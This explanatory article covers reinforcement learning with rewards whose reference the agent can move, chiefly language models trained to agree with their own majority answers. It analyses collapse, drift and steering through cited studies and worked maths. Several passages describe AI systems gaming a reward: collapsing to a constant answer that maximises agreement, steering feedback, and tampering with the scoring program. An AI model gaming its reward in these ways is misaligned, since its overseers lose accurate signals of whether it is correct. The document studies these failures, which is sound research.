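# Rewards measured against a reference point the agent can move

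## What it means for an agent to move its own reference point

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. Designers use it when good behaviour is easier to score than to spell out. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the designer as leaving the goal unstated and writing a reward that the agent can maximise only by reaching that goal. For example, an agent in a maze might lose one point for every step, and so learn the shortest way out.

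*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines an agent's policy, or way of behaving, as a mapping from states to actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the text it produces, so its policy is a probability distribution over possible answers. In each round of training, the model samples several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a reward, and an update rule adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the better-rewarded answers become more probable. The next round starts with the adjusted model.

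Many rewards compare an agent's output, y, with a reference point, b. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and a weather forecast loses more points the further it is from the weather that followed. If b doesn't depend on the agent, the agent can improve its score only by bringing y closer to b. But sometimes b depends on y, or on the parameters that produced y, and the score can then also improve because b moves closer to y. This happens when models train on their own majority answers or grade their own work, when experts are paid for agreeing with their peers, and when a forecast changes the event it forecasts.

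### Fixed, frozen and moving references

Suppose a model writes 32 solutions to an algebra problem, and each solution earns 1 if its final answer equals a stored label. If the label comes from an answer key, the reference is fixed, because nothing the model does can alter it. If the label is the most common answer the model gave before training began, the reference is frozen, because it was computed from the model once and then held constant. If the training program recomputes the most common answer from the current model at every step, the reference is moving. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studies a method of this last kind, with 32 solutions to each problem and a reward for agreeing with the majority. The line of code that compares the answer with the label is the same in all three cases, so a reader can't tell from that line alone which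 kind of reference is in use.

A frozen reference can be wrong. If the untrained model usually answers 42 and the correct answer is 41, the frozen label rewards 42 throughout training. Freezing only prevents the label from changing in response to the training it drives.

An outside check is a test of correctness that the agent's outputs cannot affect, such as an answer key or a program run. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort rewards by where their evidence comes from, and find that program tests, game outcomes and formal proof checkers are the most clearly separate from the policy. They rightly distinguish independence from validity, since a test suite can omit the case that matters, and a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a theorem that somebody mistranslated from English.

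### Three routes from the output to the reference

An agent can move its reference point most directly through the samples that make it up. In majority voting, each answer the model samples is also a vote on the label. One vote in 32 seldom decides the label, but the update that follows changes the odds of every later vote. As Yang and colleagues note, the label therefore follows the current model whether or not the model is right. With enough of this training, the model can end up giving the same answer to nearly every problem.

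A model can also move its reference point without any votes if it both writes answers and judges them. The writer and the judge share parameters, so an update meant to change the writing also changes the parameters that produce the verdicts. Yang and colleagues describe a translation system, SSR-Zero, in which a single pretrained model alternates between the two jobs. They warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to the same errors. Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge prevents training from changing the judge, but the copy still has whatever blind spots the model had when it was copied.

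An agent's outputs can also move its reference point by changing the world. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes one prediction that helps make itself true and another that helps make itself false. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, it sends drivers there and the road fills up. Outputs can also affect the people who supply feedback, so an agent that learns its reward from them may be able to influence what they teach it.

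Moving the reference point is similar to two better-known failures. In the first, the measure is fixed but faulty, and the agent finds outputs that score well for bad reasons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces this to rewards that fail to rank outputs as the designer would. The second is tampering, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses to mean inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, such as rewriting the program that computes the score. When the agent moves the reference point, the score loses its meaning even if the measure is sensible and the program is untouched, because the agent has changed what the score is measured against.

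### Drift and steering

When an agent can move its reference point, it matters whether training gives the agent credit for doing so. In drift, each update treats the reference point b as a constant. The agent shifts towards the current value of b, and b changes in response only afterwards. In steering, training rewards or selects the agent for its output's effect on b.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss of a newly deployed model into its loss on the data as they were under the old model and the change in loss that comes from the data responding to the new one. Reducing the first part is ordinary learning, and reducing the second is steering. Drift happens when training aims to reduce only the first part while the data still respond to the new model.

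In software, one instruction can make the difference. A "stop-gradient" makes the training program treat a quantity as constant while it calculates how to adjust the parameters. In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analysed a forecaster whose announced probability influences the event. With the stop-gradient, training can settle only on forecasts that match the event's probability once announced. If training instead accounts for the forecast's effect on the event, it favours whichever forecast leads to the best score, and that forecast may be inaccurate.

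The reference point b can drift without the agent intending or foreseeing it. An update needs only a list of outputs and their scores, so the agent doesn't have to represent b or predict that it will change. For example, if a model answers 42 slightly more often than 41, majority voting rewards 42, the update makes 42 more common, and the next vote is less close.

Selection can produce steering without a plan. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a toy task in which a learner predicts two random numbers. Each averages zero, so the right prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the spread of the other at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which responds only to the present error, almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues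 then ran many such learners side by side and, at intervals, overwrote the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the survivors often made less accurate predictions at one step to make the next step easier, although no single learner's update took the future into account. In the paper's terms, the incentive was already present but hidden from the learner until the outer loop of selection revealed it.

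The experimenters found a second case that needs no outer loop. An agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the agent half a point immediately and gained it a full point on the next turn. The experimenters set the learning algorithm to ignore future reward completely, so the agent should always have defected. In three runs out of five, one standard algorithm kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. This happened because the agent's current move was usually the same as its last one. When it cooperated, it usually also received the point earned by cooperating on the previous turn, and its estimates wrongly credited that point to the current move.

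These environments are tiny and were built to make moving the reference point easy to learn, so they don't show how often agents learn to do it in practice. They do show that you can't tell from the reward alone whether a system will move its reference point. The procedure around the reward also matters, presumably including what people do as part of it. A team that trains ten models on majority voting and keeps the one with the highest agreement is selecting for models that move the reference point, regardless of the update rule.

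### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how much a moving reference costs. Let T be the truth, y the agent's answer and e = y − T its error. Let the reference be a blend of the two,

b = (1 − k)T + ky,

where k is the share that comes from the agent. The loss, which the agent tries to make small, is (y − b)². Substituting for b gives y − b = (1 − k)e, so an error of e costs (1 − k)²e².

If the true value is 50 and the agent answers 60, a fixed reference (k = 0) gives an error of 10 and a penalty of 100. With k = 0.9, the reference moves to 59, so the gap and the penalty are both 1, even though the answer is still off by 10.

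If we hold the reference at 59 and retrain the agent until it matches, the recomputed reference is 58.1, and we can retrain again. Each round multiplies the error by k, taking it from 10 to 9 to 8.1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem that repeated retraining shrinks the distance to a resting point by a constant factor per round, provided that the data respond weakly enough to the model. For the squared loss used here, that factor is k.

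| Agent's share k | Cost of an error of 10 | Error after one round | Rounds until the error is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 230 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | never |

At k = 1, the reference is the agent's own answer. Every answer then has a loss of zero and retraining changes none of them, so a loss of zero gives no information about whether an answer is true. When k is less than 1, the truth is still the only answer with a loss of zero. Drift and steering both lead to it, so in theory there is no problem.

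A weak tie to the truth keeps the right optimum in this example but leaves little pressure towards it, so almost any other pressure in the system can outweigh it. Suppose the scorer accidentally adds 0.2 points for each unit by which the answer rises. Against a fixed reference, the highest-scoring answer is only 0.1 too high, which hardly anyone would notice. With k = 0.9, drift settles at an answer 1 too high, and an agent that optimises the score it actually receives, including the effect of moving the reference, settles at an answer 10 too high.

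k can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative for the traffic forecast, because the road moves away from the prediction. At k = −1, an error of 10 gives a loss of 400, and complete retraining makes the error alternate between −10 and 10 forever. Treutlein and Hudson's results cover this case. Retraining completely each round is sure to converge only if the response is smaller than the change that caused it, whereas sufficiently small steps converge for any k below 1. When k is above 1, the reference moves farther than the agent does. The truth still has the lowest loss, but drift carries the answer away from it, so knowing which answer scores best isn't enough to predict where training will end up.

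The formula in the example includes T, so part of the reference always pulls towards the truth. A majority vote has no such term, and is connected to the truth only because the model may be right more often than it is wrong in any one particular way. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured something close to k in real training, which they call policy–reward coupling. It is one minus the average gap between the reward a model receives and the reward it would have received from its own answers alone. Majority voting has the highest coupling possible. They trained a small language model on arithmetic with artificial rewards, so they could vary the coupling separately from the amount of error in the rewards. Stronger coupling improved the result on problems where the majority was right, but strengthened updates in the wrong direction where the majority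 was wrong. Coupling only weakens the pull towards the truth in the formula, but in a real system it can reverse that pull on some problems. However, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that errors on separate problems can largely cancel when a single update combines them.

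## Training a model to agree with its own majority answer

Majority voting was first used to get better answers from a finished model. You sample many solutions to a problem, ignore the working and keep the most common final answer. This usually beats a single sample, because correct solutions all reach the same answer while mistakes can lead to many different ones. In 2025, two groups of researchers rewarded models for matching their own majority answer, which lets a model train on problems without being given the correct answers.

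Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test problems themselves, without seeing their answers. One round works like this:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A program reads the final answer from each solution and makes the most common answer the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions for training and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer equals the label, and 0 if it doesn't.
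4. An update makes the rewarded solutions more probable, and the next round starts from the updated model.

Self-Rewarded Training, which Shafayat and colleagues developed at about the same time, differs only in details. It uses the same 32 solutions for the vote and the update, and it excludes any solution without a readable answer from the vote. In both methods, the label changes as the model changes.

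In an early experiment, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, to agree with its own majority answer. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

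A model can end up more accurate than its first majority votes, even though those votes supplied its first labels. A smaller model trained on problems from AMC, another school competition, finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its first votes. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels changing during training, because the majority votes improve as the model does.

Some of the improvement probably isn't mathematical. Before training, the smaller model solved 26 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36 percent of those of medium difficulty, which is odd if difficulty was holding it back. Training on the easiest problems also cut its average solution from about 2,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 600, so the model may have learned to finish and state an answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier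 work that attributes early gains from rewards like this to learning the expected format.

### Why the leading answer keeps growing

He and colleagues also worked out what a round of training does to the majority answer. Their starting point is a standard objective in which the model tries to maximise

expected reward − β × (distance from the policy at the start of the round).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the old probability of each solution by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

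With a majority-vote reward, solutions that end in the majority answer get multiplied by exp(1/β) and all others by exp(0), which is 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer before the round, its probability afterwards is

p′ = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

Dividing by 1 − p′ gives a simpler statement:

p′/(1 − p′) = exp(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

So each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). The formula contains no term for whether that answer is right.

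Suppose β = 1, so the multiplier is about 2.72, and suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right answer 35 percent of the time.

| Full rounds | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The right answer started only five points behind, but after three rounds it has almost disappeared. It shrinks at the same rate as the other losing answers because they all earn 0. If the right answer had been the one that started at 40 percent, it would have climbed to 93 percent in the same three rounds.

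In this derivation, the distance penalty restarts from the current model each round, so the anchor moves along with the label. If the distance were always measured from the original model, the multiplier would apply only once and the wrong answer's probability would stop at 0.64. That limit depends on β. Shafayat and colleagues anchored to the original model but used a coefficient of 0.001, which makes the multiplier exp(1000), so the penalty puts no practical limit on the wrong answer's probability.

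He and colleagues prove that, over repeated rounds, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1, and the remaining error shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/β) per round. Solutions that reach the majority answer by different routes keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of every other solution goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same in every round and that each round raises its probability.

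Real training takes only a small step toward the optimum each round, so the probability can rise no faster than the sequence 0.40, 0.64, 0.83, 0.93. It could also rise every round and still level off below 1. For partial steps, the theorem is a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed.

### What happens in long runs

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three collections of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME papers and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection drawn mainly from a competition mathematics website. They tested each model on competitions outside its training set. When the training problems came from MATH or AIME, rewarding agreement with the majority answer worked about as well as rewarding answers that matched a key.

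With DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did when training with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training with the key eventually reached, then fell. By step 1,200 the model ended every response with the answer 1, whatever the problem, surrounded by incoherent text. The agreement reward rose sharply just as accuracy dropped. Researchers call this "collapse", meaning that nearly all the probability ends up on one answer or template, right or wrong. Accuracy also dropped when the model trained on MATH for more than two passes through the data.

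The convergence theorem applies to a single problem and predicts that the model will settle on whichever answer led at the start. It doesn't predict a universal answer of 1, because 1 can't have been the leading answer to 17,000 different problems. For most of them, the first assumption must have failed. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update made for one changes the votes on the others. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving an identical response to every prompt earns the maximum reward and may be easier to learn than mathematics. That response also earns the maximum reward immediately on a problem the model has never seen.

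The most informative experiment used fixed labels, taken from the model's majority votes before training. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was about as high as with labels that were updated during training. Many of the fixed labels were wrong, so label errors alone can't explain the collapse. The result also weakens the case that labels must improve with the model to be useful, at least for this model and these problems.

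Two other remedies kept the moving label. Stopping early works if there are answers for a small validation set, and 1 percent of DAPO was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the data. The researchers could choose that third without an answer key by picking the problems on which the untrained model's answers agreed most.

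He and colleagues looked for settings that would avoid collapse on the full dataset. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature (how random the samples are), the batch size, the distance penalty and the number of samples per problem. Some settings delayed the collapse considerably, but even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

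Some models train much longer than others before collapsing. With the same reward and data, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version that had already had supervised training on example responses lasted longer. He et al. turned this into a diagnostic by recording the step at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key. The test needs no answer key and used less than a fifth of the tokens of full training.

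### Rewards for confidence

Related methods reward the model for being confident in its output instead of for matching the majority answer. The reference is the model's own probabilities, which change with every update. He et al. compared four such rewards with majority voting, again on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO, after tuning each one separately.

| Reward | What scores highly | How training failed |
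|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all tokens | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetitive text |

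The differences come from how each reward is calculated. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a response of 10 tokens and less than 0.00003 for a response of 100, so a reward based on the product favours very short responses. Averaging over tokens removes that bias but favours repetition, because a model that has started repeating a phrase can predict the next token almost perfectly, and each repetition raises the average. A reward based on a vote on final answers is harder to raise by shortening or repeating text, which may be why it lasted longer.

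He and colleagues then used the trajectory-level reward to train on 25 problems one at a time, checking whether the model's single most likely response was correct. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the response was correct, but the model became more confident. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This is consistent with training amplifying what the model already prefers, although the experiment didn't use majority voting.

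### Why small sets of problems are safer

If a model trains on only a few problems, it can agree with itself on all of them without giving the same answer to every problem. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. With 32 or 128 problems, performance stayed stable. With 512 or more, the reward kept rising as the model's accuracy fell. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, every 512-problem run collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

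Shafayat and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model came to give a single answer to nearly every problem, yet its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training runs out of signal. Once all the samples for a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so the update doesn't favour any of them. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, so the pressure towards a shortcut continues.

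He and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that a model can memorise a few answers through small, local changes. After 600 steps, a policy trained on 32 problems had moved only about half as far from the original model as one trained on 512. This also explains why TTRL seemed to work so well in its first tests, since most of the benchmarks were small.

A small dataset does not make the labels correct. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model still improved on other problems.

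### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

A majority vote can pick the wrong answer because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because its most likely answer is right but the samples happen to be unrepresentative. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes using a simplified case in which a problem has only two possible answers.

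Let ρ be the probability that one sample is right, and let m be the number of samples. If ρ is above ½, an infinitely large vote would be right, and if it is below ½, an infinitely large vote would be wrong. The chance that a real vote differs from the infinite one is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

This bound shrinks exponentially as m grows. For ρ = 0.6, it is 0.13 with 101 samples and 0.002 with 301, so the vote is almost sure to be right. For ρ = 0.4, the bound takes the same values, but now it limits the chance that the right answer wins. Taking more samples therefore reduces errors due to chance, but it also makes a wrong answer more likely to win when the model prefers it.

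The same goes for the earlier example, in which the wrong answer had 40 percent and the right one 35. If the remaining answers are scattered, the right answer would win about a third of the votes held with 32 samples, but only about 15 percent of those held with 300. In the first few rounds, these chance wins could be enough to change the outcome. He and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a constant majority needs many samples.

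Wang and colleagues also recorded a clear case of a wrong preference reinforcing itself. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on AIME 2025, which was far too hard for it. Almost all the labels were wrong from the start, but agreement among the samples still rose steadily towards 100 percent, and accuracy fell to zero.

Their own method makes weaker updates when a vote is close, because chance can more easily change the result. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On AIME 2025 with the small model, it collapsed like the others, as the theory predicts, because a decisive wrong majority can't be distinguished from a decisive right one using the votes alone. In the same comparison, training with a reward for low entropy collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations, while plain majority voting collapsed in 3.

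### What exploration can preserve

Another way to resist collapse is to add an exploration term, which keeps the model's answers varied. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how strong this term has to be for a single problem with n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls every answer's probability towards 1/n.

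Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. Agreement pushes the leader up, exploration pulls it down, and the two balance when

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M).

The thresholds come from this equation. At M = 1/n, where all answers are equally likely, c = 1/n. The right-hand side is largest at M = ½, where c = n/(4(n − 1)). With ten answers, the thresholds are 0.1 and about 0.28.

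When the exploration strength c is below 0.1, the model almost always commits to whichever answer led at the start. Above 0.28, it always ends up giving all ten answers equally often. In between, the result depends on where training begins. At c = 0.2, the equation has solutions at M = 0.24 and M = 0.76. A leader that starts above 24 percent rises to 76 percent, and one that starts lower falls to 10 percent. Preventing a collapse therefore takes weaker exploration than undoing one.

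These numbers apply to only one reward. For TTRL's majority vote with ten answers and 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang calculate thresholds of 0.363 and 0.766. They don't count raising the sampling temperature, a common remedy, as exploration, because it affects how fast the model collapses but not whether it collapses.

No value of c makes the right answer overtake a wrong answer that starts ahead. The exploration term and the vote both treat all answers alike, so training on a single problem can't change the order of the answers. If the wrong answer starts at 40 percent and the right one at 35, the wrong one stays ahead, or the two end up level at very high c. Exploration can keep the right answer from vanishing, which matters if something else, such as a program test, will later be used to choose among the samples.

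Hwang and Hwang tried this on 128 MATH-500 problems, selected so that the initial leading answer was wrong on half of them. They added a reward bonus for rare answers before the training program rescaled rewards within each group of samples. Without the bonus, 66 to 79 percent of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps, and with it at most 2 percent had. When they added the bonus after the rescaling instead, the same strength failed to prevent collapse, and the bonus had to be roughly two to four times as strong to work.

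The benefits were mixed. With the bonus, 71 percent of problems had at least one correct answer among 32 samples, compared with 56 percent without it, but a single sample was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without it. When a separate model picked the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 57 percent with the bonus and 53 percent without it, but the untrained model reached 60 percent. With a good selector, skipping the training would have been better on these problems.

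### Filtering the votes and checking them

Several groups have tried to improve the label. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, object that a vote reduces dozens of solutions to one answer and discards all other information about their distribution. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a majority answer as the label only when it meets strict consensus criteria, and adds negative labels that rule answers out.

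Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, sort solutions into a more confident and a less confident group and base the label mainly on the first. They also make smaller updates on problems where the samples contain very few different answers, because they had seen agreement rise faster than accuracy. When they ran plain majority voting with Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, agreement soon reached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

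The gains from filtering were small compared with the remaining gap to training on true answers. On AIME 2024, plain voting reached 22.1 percent and the filtered version 23.5, while training on the same problems with their true answers reached 62.7. On AMC the figures were 52.3, 56.5 and 82.6. A filter of this kind gets all its information from the model, so it helps little when the model is confidently wrong.

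Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add evidence from outside the vote. A second language model translates each solution into a short Python program, and the solution passes if running the program produces the solution's stated answer. Solutions that pass get extra votes, typically five instead of one. Say 13 of 32 solutions give the same wrong answer and 11 give the right one. If one of the 13 passes and four of the 11 do, the wrong answer gets 17 votes and the right answer gets 27, so the right answer becomes the label.

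This beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Liao and colleagues tried. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, accuracy rose from 15.8 to 20.8 percent on AIME 2024 and from 73.0 to 74.6 percent on MATH-500. The effect was largest on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The untrained model solved 52 percent of these puzzles. Training on majority votes lowered that to 49 percent, while training on votes weighted by a logic solver raised it to 79 percent.

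The check isn't fully independent of the model. The computer calculates reliably, but the program it runs is a translation of the model's own solution. If the solution sets up the wrong equation, a faithful translation solves the wrong equation too. The translating model also makes mistakes, and its verdicts were right only 73 to 75 percent of the time. Giving extra votes to solutions that passed therefore worked better than throwing out every solution that failed. When Liao and colleagues used a translator that could barely write code, the labels became less stable than with plain voting.

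## When wrong self-generated labels do harm and when they do not

On a single problem, rewarding the majority answer can only make that answer more common, whether it is right or wrong. Yet when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 problems, the accuracy of its majority answers, taken over 64 samples each, rose from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. On nearly a fifth of the problems, a right answer must have replaced a wrong one that training had been rewarding as the majority answer.

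Wilson and colleagues argue that the model improved on those problems because it trained on other problems. A training update is a list of changes, one for each parameter, and you can picture it as an arrow with a length and a direction. Each problem in a batch contributes an arrow. The training program adds the arrows and moves the parameters along the sum, which changes the model's answers to every problem.

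A problem's own update direction contributes little to how training changes the model's output on that problem. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step in that direction changed the output less than twice as much as a step in another problem's direction. In batches of 64 or more, the problem's own direction accounted for less than 1 percent of the change. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems with a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

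### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G_vote be the update from majority votes and G_key the update that an answer key would have given on the same samples. Wilson and colleagues split the first into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β)G_key + E,

where E is at right angles to G_key. The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the answer-key update that the votes fail to deliver. The misdirection is the length of E divided by the length of G_key. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, so the model still moves the right way, only more slowly. Misdirection moves it somewhere else.

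At the start of training Qwen3-4B-Base, the shrinkage was about −0.05, so the votes delivered slightly more than the full answer-key update. The misdirection was 0.43, which put the two updates 22 degrees apart. After 20 steps of training on votes, the shrinkage was 0.02, the misdirection 0.24 and the angle 14 degrees.

Whether wrong labels cause much misdirection depends on how their arrows add up. Take B arrows of length s, and let ρ be the average cosine between pairs of them. A cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The length of the sum is

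s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

If ρ is 0, the sum grows with the square root of B, like someone's typical distance from the start after B steps in random directions. If ρ is even slightly positive, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B. Training on true labels for different problems tends to teach the model some of the same things, so the arrows for those labels share a direction. If the errors don't share a direction, a bigger batch makes their sum smaller relative to the sum from the true labels.

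For example, suppose that 30 percent of the labels are wrong and that each error arrow has the same length as a true arrow. Suppose also that the true arrows have ρ = 0.022, the value Wilson and colleagues measured on problems where the majority was right.

| Problems in the batch | Misdirection if the errors share no direction | Misdirection if the errors are as aligned as the true signal |
|---|---|---|
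| 16 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart in a small batch. In a large batch, the unshared errors shrink towards zero, but the shared errors never fall below 0.30.

A real majority vote made errors of the unshared kind. At the start of training, their average cosine was 0.0004 or less, about the same as with a completely random reward on the same samples.

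Most rewards can be right even when most labels are wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a measurement from the start of TTRL training in which 37 percent of the labels were right but 92 percent of the rewards were. Most wrong answers don't match the wrong label, so they earn 0, just as they would have with the right label. This protection weakens as the model's answers become more alike.

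### The comparison on five models

Even with an answer key, two updates computed from different problems don't point the same way, because much of each update is specific to its problem. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems into halves and compared the vote update on one half with the key update on the other. They then corrected the cosine for how closely updates of the same kind matched across the halves. A corrected cosine of 1 means that the vote and key updates would point the same way given unlimited problems.

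| Model | Key against key | Vote against key | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

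Sampling error can push the estimate above 1, although the true cosine can't exceed 1. The evidence is strongest for the smallest Qwen model. For the smaller Llama model, the interval reaches down to 0.92, which would be an angle of 23 degrees.

The comparison also leaves out every problem on which the model's samples were all right or all wrong, because an answer key gives no update there. For Qwen3-4B-Base this removed 92 of 256 problems. A vote also gives no update when every sample is right, but it still produces rewards when the samples are wrong in different ways. When Wilson and colleagues put the missing problems back, the corrected cosine hardly changed, at 0.985, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Problems the model never solves may not push it in a consistent direction, but they add a lot of noise.

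### Random flips and flips that follow a rule

Suppose a fault flips each reward with probability ε, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A right answer then earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so the gap between them is 1 − 2ε instead of 1. The update depends only on how rewards differ within a problem's group of samples, so the expected update is

(1 − 2ε) × G_key.

With 30 percent of rewards flipped, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong answers 0.3. The expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.4 of its length. At 50 percent it is zero, and beyond that it reverses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a more general form of this factor, Youden's J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate.

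Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of the pattern of errors separately from their number. Using one set of samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they flipped the same share of rewards either at random or by one rule for every problem, which flipped the rewards for the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by rule |
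|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The rule favours short answers on every problem, so its errors all push the update in the same direction. At 30 percent, the update points slightly away from the one the answer key would give. This is the study's clearest evidence that the pattern of errors can matter more than their rate.

Full training runs don't always follow the formula. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards flipped on 30 percent of questions, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

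### Why training on true labels still ends ahead

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems in the same order, once with votes and once with an answer key. After 20 steps, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24 points with votes and 26 with the key. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with votes, but to 84.5 percent with the key. Training with votes therefore produced most of the single-attempt gain but only about a quarter of the majority-answer gain. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap, so the errors left over within each batch probably don't explain it.

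Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those had a right one afterwards. That is about three times the rate at which majorities change when you sample the model again without further training. Almost none of these problems were in the training set, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

This supports Wilson and colleagues' answer to the puzzle, but it falls well short of the 19-point rise they set out to explain. Zuo and colleagues used a different model and trained it on the test problems themselves. Learning across problems does occur, but this experiment doesn't show that it accounts for the whole rise.

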